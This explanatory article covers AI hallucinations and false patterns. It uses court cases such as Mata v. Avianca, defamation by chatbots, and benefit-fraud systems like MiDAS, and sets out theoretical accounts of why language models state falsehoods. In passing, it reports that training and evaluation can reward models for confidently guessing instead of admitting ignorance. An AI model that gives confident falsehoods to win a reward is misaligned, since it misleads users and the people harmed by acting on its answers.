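# Hallucinations and false patterns: unreliable AI output and how to regulate it

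## What hallucinations and false patterns are

In artificial intelligence (AI), a hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a system presents as fact, such as a wrong date of birth or a court case that never took place. A false pattern is one that holds in the data a system learned from but not in the cases people use it for. Hallucinations occur mainly in generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and false patterns mainly in predictive AI, which assigns a score or label to a case, such as a fraud risk or a diagnosis. Wrong outputs of both kinds usually look exactly like correct ones.

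### How the two kinds of system learn

A large language model, the kind of generative system behind most chatbots, learns from a very large collection of text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that, given the words so far, the model assigns a high probability to the word that came next in the text. Developers then refine the model in a second stage, post-training, often to reduce false statements. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next word, selects one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats. Much of what people write is true, so much of the output is too, but this basic procedure includes no step that checks whether a statement is true.

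*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two simple examples of hallucination. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. When asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, three popular models each gave a plausible title and a year, all of them wrong.

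A predictive system learns from examples with known answers, such as photographs labelled with the name of the animal or records of past loans that show whether the borrower repaid. The developer cannot write down a rule that gives the right answer for every input, so an algorithm searches for a function that makes as few errors as possible on the examples. Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit a fixed set of examples perfectly, and that the developer has only limited control over which one the search will find. They illustrate this with a program that tells cows from camels. People tend to photograph cows on grass and camels in deserts, so a function that uses the colour of the ground does well on ordinary photographs but will probably label a cow standing on sand as a camel.

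### What counts as a hallucination

Most definitions of hallucination agree on the core. Kalai and colleagues describe plausible falsehoods, and NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US standards agency, describes false content that a system states with confidence and that may mislead its users. But people measure truth against different things. Suppose a user gives a model a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no address. A researcher who works on summaries would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general knowledge would call it correct.

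The example comes from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), which argues that every verdict of this kind depends on three choices that evaluators often leave unstated: which source counts as the truth, how much of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Once the evaluator has made these choices, each claim in an output can be judged true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is judged false; unknown claims do not count. The same test covers AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks step by step. If an agent reports that it is clicking a "Submit" button on a page whose only buttons read "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", it is hallucinating, because its action implies a false claim about the page. An agent that reads the page correctly but presses the wrong button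 has made a planning error instead.

The choice of source also yields the most common division in the field, between output that contradicts the prompt ("intrinsic" hallucination) and output that contradicts the world ("extrinsic"). A summary of an earnings report contains an intrinsic error if the report shows revenue below forecasts and the summary puts it above them. Miscounting the letters in a word given in the prompt is also intrinsic. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The invented birthdays are extrinsic, because only an outside record could refute them. A buyer can therefore test for intrinsic errors using only the input and the output, but needs a trustworthy reference to test for extrinsic ones.

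"Extrinsic" has no settled meaning. Liu and colleagues note that in older work on summaries it covered any statement the source document could not confirm, even a true one. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of hallucination tests, applies it to output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and so does not count an answer that went out of date because the world changed. That definition is reasonable for studying models but less useful to someone who asks a chatbot for this year's tax threshold and gets last year's. For that person, the sensible reference is the current world, and the answer is false. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition directly shapes what a test measures. A vendor's promise of "40% fewer hallucinations" therefore means little unless the vendor states what the output is checked against.

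Hallucination differs from lying, which is usually taken to mean saying something you believe is false in order to make the listener believe it. It is disputed whether language models have beliefs, but the definition of hallucination does not depend on the answer. Researchers disagree about how much a model's inner workings should matter. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* focuses on wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details. For example, a model given identical instructions to name the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. The paper separates these errors from those a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them, and from falsehoods produced in pursuit of a reward. Liu and colleagues likewise exclude cases where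 training has rewarded a confident answer despite uncertainty, whereas Kalai and colleagues consider such guessing central to the problem. Anyone trying to repair a model needs these distinctions, but a person reading the answer cannot see them and is misled in either case.

Opinions fall outside the definition because no record can contradict the view that a novel is dull. Hedged statements are harder to classify. Liu and colleagues exclude "X is likely true" because it is too vague to be wrong, but include "X is 70% likely" because an evaluator can test it over many such statements. Requested fiction is not a hallucination either, because nobody presents it as fact, and NIST observes that in audio, images and video, invention may be what the user wants. Whether invented content is a hallucination depends on how it is used, so an imaginary precedent that is harmless in a short story would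 be a hallucination in a legal brief.

Many critics object to the word "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that a hallucination is a sensory experience, which language models do not have. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for details that a patient makes up without recognising them as false. NIST also uses "confabulation". Some philosophers favour "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk produced without concern for whether it is true. Sariyar (2026), in *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts*, rejects all of these terms because each implies perception, agency or motive. The objections have merit, but "hallucination" is now too established to replace, as Liu and colleagues concede, and the alternatives can also confuse. In NIST's guidance, "confabulation" covers any confident falsehood, while in the work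 on semantic entropy it means only arbitrary ones, so a contract that uses either "hallucination" or "confabulation" should define it.

### What counts as a false pattern

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither thing causes the other and the link comes from chance or a third factor. This definition is too broad for judging a predictive system. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and bright nights. The phase of the moon drives both, so the link is stable, and a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night sky might do fairly well. A pattern is false, in the sense that matters to a user, when it breaks down where the user relies on it. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, comes close to this in its formal definition, which is an association between a label and an attribute that does not predict the label. Such an attribute becomes a shortcut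 when a model relies on it to decide.

Bell and Wang describe a 2018 study in which Zech and colleagues examined models that identify pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. One model had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient at the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different places, so its position indicated how common pneumonia was among the patients there. One can fault this model because the token has nothing to do with lungs, because it will fail at a fourth hospital, because no doctor would reason that way, or because patients could be harmed. Bell and Wang find all four complaints in the research literature, but few papers that rely on a formal causal definition. For a hospital about to buy the system, the failure at a new site is the complaint to start with, because it is the one a test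 on the hospital's own patients can settle.

A prediction can fail even when the pattern behind it is real, because the outcome is uncertain. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* uses the example of a weather forecast: if a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on many days, and it rains on 30% of them, the forecasts are sound even though the other 70% stay dry. A single failed prediction therefore proves almost nothing about a model. A false pattern shows up over many cases, as a gap between what the model led its users to expect and what happened.

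Bias is a separate problem that concerns who is affected by the errors. NIST describes systems that perform worse for some groups or languages than for others, and warns that if people trust such a system equally for everyone, the badly served groups may end up worse off than with no system at all. A false pattern can cause bias, for instance when a shortcut works for the majority but fails for a minority. But a shortcut can also fail everyone alike, as the one based on the colour of the ground does, and a model can be less accurate for a group because its training data included few examples from that group. Even a true pattern can be unfair to use. A postcode might reliably predict unpaid loans in every town and still be a poor reason to turn down a careful borrower who lives there.

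### Measuring predictions

The same few measures come up whenever people argue about predictive systems, and one invented example can illustrate them all. A benefits office runs 100 claims through a fraud-detection model. Ten of the claims are fraudulent.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 (true positives) | 12 (false positives) | 20 |
| Not flagged | 2 (false negatives) | 78 (true negatives) | 80 |
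| All | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The model gets 86 of the 100 claims right, fewer than the 90 it would get right by never flagging anyone. Precision, the share of flagged cases that deserved the flag, is more informative. Here it is 8 out of 20, or 40%, so most of the people flagged are honest.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all cases examined that have the condition. In this office, it is 10%. Suppose a second office buys the same model, but only 2% of its claims are fraudulent. Out of 1,000 claims, the model would still catch 80% of the frauds (16 of 20) and flag about 13% of the honest claimants (about 131 people), so precision would drop to roughly 11%. A precision figure from one place can therefore badly mislead a buyer in another, even though the model is the same.

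Many models return a score instead of a yes or no, and the office chooses the cut-off. A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often the predicted outcome occurs. Eight of the 20 flagged claims are fraudulent, so a model that gives them an average fraud risk of 40% is well calibrated on them. An average of 80% would make officials far too confident that the claims are fraudulent. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures only how well the model ranks fraudulent claims above honest ones. Pairing each of the ten fraudulent claims with each of the 90 honest ones gives 900 pairs. If the fraudulent claim has the higher score in 765 of them, the AUC is 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. Doubling every score would ruin the calibration without changing the AUC, so a high AUC alone is weak evidence that a system is fit for use. For medical models, *Performance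 evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends focusing on ranking, calibration and whether the model leads to better decisions on average, and warns that poor calibration leads to systematic over- or undertreatment.

### Which error is easier to catch

All of these measures assume that somebody eventually learns the right answer. With hallucinations, somebody often can on the same day, by checking a birthday in a register, a judgment in the law reports, or a summary against the original document. But if a system writes up a consultation that nobody recorded, the only evidence against an invented symptom is the memory of the two people in the room. NIST also notes that models may support a wrong answer with made-up citations or reasoning, which can lead people to trust it when they shouldn't. Still, most factual claims can be checked against an existing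 record, and the obstacle is the time it takes.

A prediction about a person concerns something that has not happened yet, and the decision that follows may prevent anyone from finding out whether the prediction was right. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. The bank does see when an approved borrower defaults, so it records only one of the two kinds of error. A decision can also hide an error by changing the outcome. If a hospital treats a patient whom the model put at high risk and the patient recovers, the treatment may have worked, or the patient may never have been in danger. How hard it is to find errors depends on what people do with the score. The benefits office will discover most of its 12 false positives if it investigates each flagged claim, but if it stops the payments automatically, it may hear only from those claimants who manage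 to appeal.

Both errors can also occur in one system, because people use language models to judge people as well as to write. NIST warns that inferences which generative models draw from personal data can contribute to adverse decisions. For example, a recruiter might paste a CV into a chatbot and ask for a summary and a mark out of ten. The summary may credit the applicant with a degree she does not have, which the recruiter can discover by checking the CV. The mark may be based on a phrase that happened to accompany success in the training text. The recruiter could not learn that from the CV, and if the recruiter rejects her, nobody will see how she would have done the job.

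## How the errors harm people

A wrong output causes harm only when someone acts on it, repeats it or files it. A user may follow false advice, or pass on a false claim about a named person. An error may end up in a document that later readers trust, and an office may punish someone because of a wrong score. The person harmed often never used the system.

### Acting on a falsehood

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online and ate for three months. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He became paranoid and began to hallucinate, and doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold during what became a three-week stay.

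The doctors never saw his conversation with the chatbot. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the man may have taken a true statement about one use and applied it to another. The case is good evidence that people risk harming themselves by acting on chatbot answers, but weaker evidence that the chatbot hallucinated.

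Court filings leave a much better trail, because judges usually describe the false citations in their written decisions.

### Invented cases in court

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, who normally worked in state courts, used ChatGPT to look for federal precedents. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the resulting filing on 1 March 2023. According to the judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), LoDuca had checked it for style but had read none of the cases it cited.

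Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of those cases. The court could not find several of them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. By the time LoDuca and Schwartz replied, Schwartz had searched for one decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and failed to find it. He testified that he had assumed it was unpublished or hard to get and "just never thought it could be made up." On 25 April the two lawyers filed text that they presented as excerpts from the decisions, but ChatGPT had generated that text too. The *Varghese* excerpt starts as a claim over one man's death, turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and breaks off without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The excerpt also carries a docket number that belongs to a different case and cites further decisions that do not exist.

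The lawyers began to admit the truth only on 25 May, after the court had ordered one of them to explain why it should not punish him. Castel found that both had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm a total of $5,000. He also made them write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. In a separate ruling the same day, he dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late. The harms Castel listed include the opponent's wasted money, the court's wasted time, and the harm to the client, who may lose arguments that real precedents would have supported. The sanctions were largely for what the lawyers did after the hallucination, and Castel wrote that the record would look quite different if they had owned up in March or April.

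Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, began collecting court decisions involving AI hallucinations in April 2025. His public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use remained an allegation. MPR News (2025) put the total at 206 in July 2025. It had reached 1,455 by 17 May 2026, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives 2,334 on 23 November.

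Most of the people responsible for AI hallucinations in court filings represent themselves. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) counts more than 800 decisions involving licensed lawyers among over 2,000 worldwide. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and found 1,492 American entries, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The pattern is similar in Britain, where the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of confirmed and suspected cases. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes 64 of the first 100 entries to people representing themselves and 18 to lawyers, with the other 18 mixed or unclear.

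An entry in Charlotin's database need not mean a punishment, since some judges only issue a warning. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 116 marked as carrying a professional sanction and 158 with a sum of money attached. The median sum was $3,000. The totals mix penalties with awards of the other side's legal fees, which helps to explain how the largest reached $110,204. Vaquill's summaries of five well-known orders suggest how much a lawyer's honesty counts once someone has spotted the problem:

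| Case | Consequence | What the lawyers did |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023) | $5,000 | Made false and misleading statements to the court |
| *People v. Crabill* (Colorado, 2023) | Suspension for a year and a day, 90 days of it served | Noticed the fakes before the hearing, kept quiet and blamed an intern |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, 2025–26) | $110,204 | Deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims resting on them |
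| *Fletcher v. Experian* (Fifth Circuit, 2026) | $2,500 | Was not forthcoming and did not accept responsibility |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court | Filed a correction without disclosing the use of AI |

Clients can suffer too. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California attorney from an insurance dispute in Massachusetts over fictitious citations in three filings, so his clients had to continue without him. The judge also ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. People without a lawyer may lose the case itself. In a 2023 dispute in Maine, the court dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint and made the litigant pay the other side's fees and costs.

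Consultants have been caught in the same way. In 2025 the Australian government published a review, bought from Deloitte for about A$440,000, of the computer system that penalises jobseekers for missing their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a language model. The department said that the recommendations still stood. They may have, but readers could no longer rely on the footnotes to find out what supported them. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) reported hallucinations in another large firm's work.

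### False claims about named people

Mata's lawyers also put false statements about uninvolved judges and an uninvolved company into a public file. ChatGPT had attributed *Varghese* to three real judges, one of whom sits on a different court, and had said that its defendant, a real airline, filed for bankruptcy in China. Castel listed damage to the reputations of judges and companies named in fake opinions among the harms those opinions cause.

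The damage can be more personal. In 2023 the law professor Eugene Volokh asked ChatGPT for examples of sexual harassment by professors at American law schools. One answer was that Jonathan Turley, of George Washington University, had harassed a student on a trip to Alaska, and it cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. Turley had never taken students to Alaska, and he learned of the accusation when Volokh wrote to him.

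Without that message he might never have known. Someone accused in a newspaper story can find it and demand a correction, because every reader gets the same story. But a chatbot generates a new answer for each user, who may be an employer or a landlord with no reason to tell the person accused. Some people who did find out have sued for defamation.

### Errors that enter the record

A falsehood is harder to catch once it is in an official document, because the next reader assumes somebody has already checked it. In the Mata affair, even the lawyers whom Schwartz and his firm hired to defend them were misled. Castel notes that the first version of their brief listed three of the fake cases in its table of authorities, which is meant to index real precedents. The lawyers caught and corrected the mistake themselves.

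In 2026 the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, relied on two cases that do not exist, *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland*, to oppose the appeals of two people whom Romania wanted to extradite. Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026) traces them from the CPS's first grounds of opposition into a later document by a junior barrister. Nobody noticed the fake cases in the papers before the court when it considered whether to allow the appeals to proceed. They were discovered before the full hearing, and the judge said that they had no effect on his decision to reject the appeals.

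The CPS accepted that generative AI was probably the source of the invented authorities, but told the judge that "the operative cause was human error in the failure to verify the authorities" (Legal Futures, *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*). Solicitors Journal's *Tobosaru v Romania* reports that a review of 78 other cases handled by the same lawyer found no comparable problems. This gives some reassurance about that lawyer, but doesn't show how many other invented authorities have passed through the same office.

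Another non-existent case soon appeared in a senior prosecutor's written reasons for continuing to prosecute a boy for a serious offence allegedly committed when he was 11. The reasons referred three times to a 2024 decision called *R v J*. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reported on 2 November that both sides now agreed there was no such decision. The prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a genuine 2009 ruling. The boy's lawyers replied that the principles she had set out were not in that case either.

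The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but let the prosecution go on because, in the court's view, the principles were not wrong in law. The judges did not say how *R v J* had got into the record, so this is not a proven hallucination, and a lawyer can misremember a case name without using AI. The source of the error made little difference to the boy, because an official had justified a grave decision about him with an authority that he could not read.

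Medical notes can go wrong in the same way. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) ran recordings of people with and without a language disorder through Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system. About 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had spoken, and more than a third of these were harmful, for example because they added violence to the account. The study tested versions from 2023, so the rate may be different for today's systems. But companies have used Whisper to build tools that write up medical consultations, and if a clinic deletes the recording, an invented symptom or drug can stay in a patient's file for the next doctor to rely on.

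### Acting on a wrong score

Predictive systems can harm many people at once, even when they are accurate by ordinary standards. Suppose an agency screens 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims:

- 90% of 1,000 fraudulent claims: 900 correctly flagged
- 5% of 99,000 honest claims: 4,950 wrongly flagged
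- total flagged: 5,850, of which 4,950, or about 85%, are innocent

The detector gets almost 95,000 of the 100,000 claims right, so its seller could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. But only about 15% of the claimants it flags are guilty, because so few claims are fraudulent. For at least half of the flagged claimants to be guilty, the detector could wrongly flag at most about 0.9% of honest claims.

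What happens to the 4,950 depends on what a flag sets off. If an official rings each of them and asks for a payslip, they lose an afternoon. If the agency stops their payments and demands money back, some will lose their homes. (A score can also do harm by being too low, as when a hospital's alarm misses a patient with sepsis.)

In Michigan, a flag could lead to a finding of fraud without any official looking at the claim. In October 2013, the state's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared what claimants and employers had reported. Employers reported wages by the quarter and claimants by the week, so the system could spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. If a worker earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost her job, this method would show her earning $500 a week for all 13 weeks, including the seven for which she had truthfully reported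 earning nothing.

The system then sent out a questionnaire asking, among other things, whether the claimant had intentionally given false information. Anyone who didn't answer within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud. Many never saw the questions because the agency had sent them to an old address or an online account they no longer used. The agency demanded repayment of the benefits, plus interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took wages and tax refunds to collect the money. Some of the accused went bankrupt.

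The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part, or about 44,000 wrong findings in total. The lower rate suggests that human involvement helped, although staff may have handled different kinds of cases, and 44% is still a high error rate. The 85% matches the figure in the invented example only by coincidence. The errors in the example come from the rarity of fraud, while many of those in Michigan came from a crude assumption about wages and from treating silence as guilt.

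By 2017 the agency had refunded about $21 million. Claimants also sought damages for the harm the accusations had caused, and the agency fought that claim for years. In 2022 Michigan's highest court ruled that they could sue the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. MiDAS applied fixed rules that people had written, and nothing in the public record suggests that machine learning made these decisions. Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar averaging mistake with annual tax records and raised unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of people.

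Machine learning played a smaller part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal than people often assume. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on correct and incorrect past applications to score the risk that a new application contained errors. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, without knowing why they had scored highly. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found the use of this input discriminatory and unlawful, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

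Most of the financial ruin came afterwards, from rules and officials. The authority held that parents who could not document part of their childcare costs had no right to any of the benefit, so it could demand the whole year's benefit back over a missing receipt or a small unpaid contribution. Families often owed tens of thousands of euros. If officials classed the shortfall as deliberate or grossly negligent, they also refused a manageable repayment plan. Many parents got into trouble without a score being involved, because investigators who suspected a childminding agency sometimes stopped payments to all the families who used it.

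Parents lost jobs and homes, and some marriages broke down. The authorities took more than 1,600 children of affected families into care at some point, but Statistics Netherlands compared these families with similar ones and found no sign that the scandal had made this more likely. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The state then offered each recognised victim at least €30,000 and cancelled many of their debts. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, but nobody has established how many of them the model had flagged. A fairer model would have spared some families, but anyone it still flagged would have faced the same all-or-nothing rule.

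### What case reports cannot show

The growth of Charlotin's database does not measure how often AI misleads lawyers. Even a perfect count of fake citations would not yield an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes an attempt to estimate that number from the text of the filings. The researchers found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California, but one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

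The counts also don't show who is most careless. People without lawyers may dominate the lists because they check less, because they use chatbots more, or because judges examine their filings more closely. For this reason, Lee warns against using the British figures to compare error rates.

Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," and American courts do receive millions of new cases a year. His quarterly count has also been falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. That is plausible, but judges take time to rule and decisions take time to reach the database, so the latest figures may still rise. Lee had also expected better technology to make the problem fade, and writes that he was wrong.

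A fall in fake citations could also mean that the remaining errors are harder to see. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, or relied on real decisions that another court had since set aside. Looking up citations will not expose a needless concession, and a judge has little reason to mention one, so the client may lose without anyone noticing the error. In 2025 Charlotin told reporters he suspected there were "many, many, many more" hallucinations than he had found.

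The errors of predictive systems are also hard to count. Newspapers report a scandal when enough people complain, but people who are ill, frightened or unsure of the language often pay what is demanded instead. Michigan's error rate is known because its agency reviewed all the fraud findings from a fixed period, including those that nobody had appealed, though the review could not count the frauds that MiDAS had missed.

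## Why language models state falsehoods

In the fake *Varghese* decision, ChatGPT imitated the form of a judgment well and made up the content. Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation for such errors. Form, like spelling or grammar, follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, but many individual facts follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen such a fact can only guess. They prove that pretraining makes some errors hard to avoid, and argue that developers' tests then discourage models from admitting ignorance.

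### Errors from pretraining

Models repeat some falsehoods, such as popular misconceptions, because their training text contains them. But Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would produce errors even if every sentence in that text were true. Their proof links generating statements to the easier task of telling valid statements from invalid ones.

Take all the plausible statements on some subject and divide them into a set of valid ones, V, and a set of errors, E. "I don't know" counts as valid. Then build a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the kind of text the model learns from, and half are errors picked at random. A language model can sort these items, because it gives every statement a probability. Call a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. The theorem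 is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that a statement the model generates is an error.
- **err_iiv** is the share of test items that the model sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is usually small, since a person has one birthday and 364 wrong dates.
- **δ** measures calibration. Take every statement above the cut-off, and add up the probabilities that the model gives them. Then add up how often the same statements occur in real text. δ is the difference between the two totals.

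One of the two kinds of sorting mistake the model can make is to give an error a probability above the cut-off of 1/|E|. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so this mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The model may also give valid statements a probability below the cut-off. Suppose this happens to statements that make up 30% of real text, and therefore 15% of the test. If δ is close to zero, the model must also generate statements from below the cut-off about 30% of the time. There are few valid statements below the cut-off, and the model gives each a tiny probability, so nearly all of that 30% must be errors.

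For example, suppose a model has never seen a person's date of birth and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as invalid, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. No statement is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

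The theorem is informative only if δ is small. Pretraining tends to make it small because it reduces the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that is high when the model gives real text a low probability. Suppose the statements above the cut-off make up 50% of real text but the model gives them 60%. Scaling those probabilities down slightly and the others up would reduce the penalty. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals how steeply the penalty would fall at the start of this adjustment, so a large δ means that training stopped while an easy improvement remained. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

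A model can have a small δ even if it has little information about the facts. The model in the birthday example has a δ of zero and no information about the person.

### Facts that appear only once

Some facts are arbitrary, meaning that nobody could work them out from the rest of the text. The paper shows that a base model, which has only been through pretraining, gets at least about as large a share of these facts wrong as the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

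The number depends on facts the model has seen because it rests on an estimate devised by Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will be a species not yet on the list. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data belong to people who appear only once, about 20% of future questions will concern people who never appeared, and the model has to guess their birthdays. The theorem does not imply that the model forgets the birthdays it saw once.

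The full version subtracts some correction terms:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of training examples whose question appears, with an answer, exactly once; N is the number of training examples; and |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question. The inequality holds with at least 99% probability. With sr at 20%, 364 wrong dates and δ at zero, the minimum error rate is about 19% for a billion examples but less than 8% for a million. "At least about 20%" therefore applies only to very large training sets. It also assumes that users ask about the same mix of people as the training data covers, and the paper predicts more errors when they don't.

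*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, notes that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the link between hallucinations, facts seen once and calibration.

The result explains some errors much better than others. Training data mention every country's capital many times, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate for capitals, and models rarely get them wrong. But training data also mention published books and articles repeatedly, on authors' web pages, in CVs and in other articles, and models have still often invented references. These errors do not contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum, but something else must be producing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may be poorly suited to the task, since a neural network stores titles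 less reliably than a database does.

A simple example of an unsuitable model is one that predicts each word from the previous two, as language models of the 1980s and 1990s often did. Such a model makes the same predictions after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in the same two words. If the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind" and both openings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

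Modern models have a similar difficulty with letters because they process text in chunks and may receive DEEPSEEK as D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds, but DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Not every hallucination, therefore, comes from a gap in the training data.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

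The theorem does not rule out a model that makes no errors. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes none, but it is useless at predicting text, so its δ is large and the theorem's minimum error rate no longer applies. Kalai and colleagues describe a more helpful program that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator. It would give the chemical symbol for gold, work out 3 + 8 and decline everything else. From this they conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their paper came largely from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the problem being fixable, but anyone can check the counterexample.

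They were responding in part to Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), whose *Hallucination is Inevitable* reached the opposite conclusion with a technique that Georg Cantor devised to compare infinite sets. The proof starts with a list of models, h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, which may include every language model in use at every stage of its training, and a list of all possible questions, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then defines the correct answer to s₀ as something other than h₀'s answer, the correct answer to s₁ as something other than h₁'s answer, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong at least once.

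The result is stronger if the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. Each model then fails on infinitely many questions. For example, h₅ is wrong about s₅ and every question after it. More training data or a different design does not help, because the list can include the improved model too.

The proof is sound, but it is weak evidence about chatbots. Its "truth" is a function built to contradict the models, unlike ordinary facts such as the chemical symbol for gold. The definition of hallucination is also unusually broad. Xu and colleagues allow exactly one correct output for each question and count any other output as a hallucination, including "I don't know" unless that is the correct output. Under the usual definition, a model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer.

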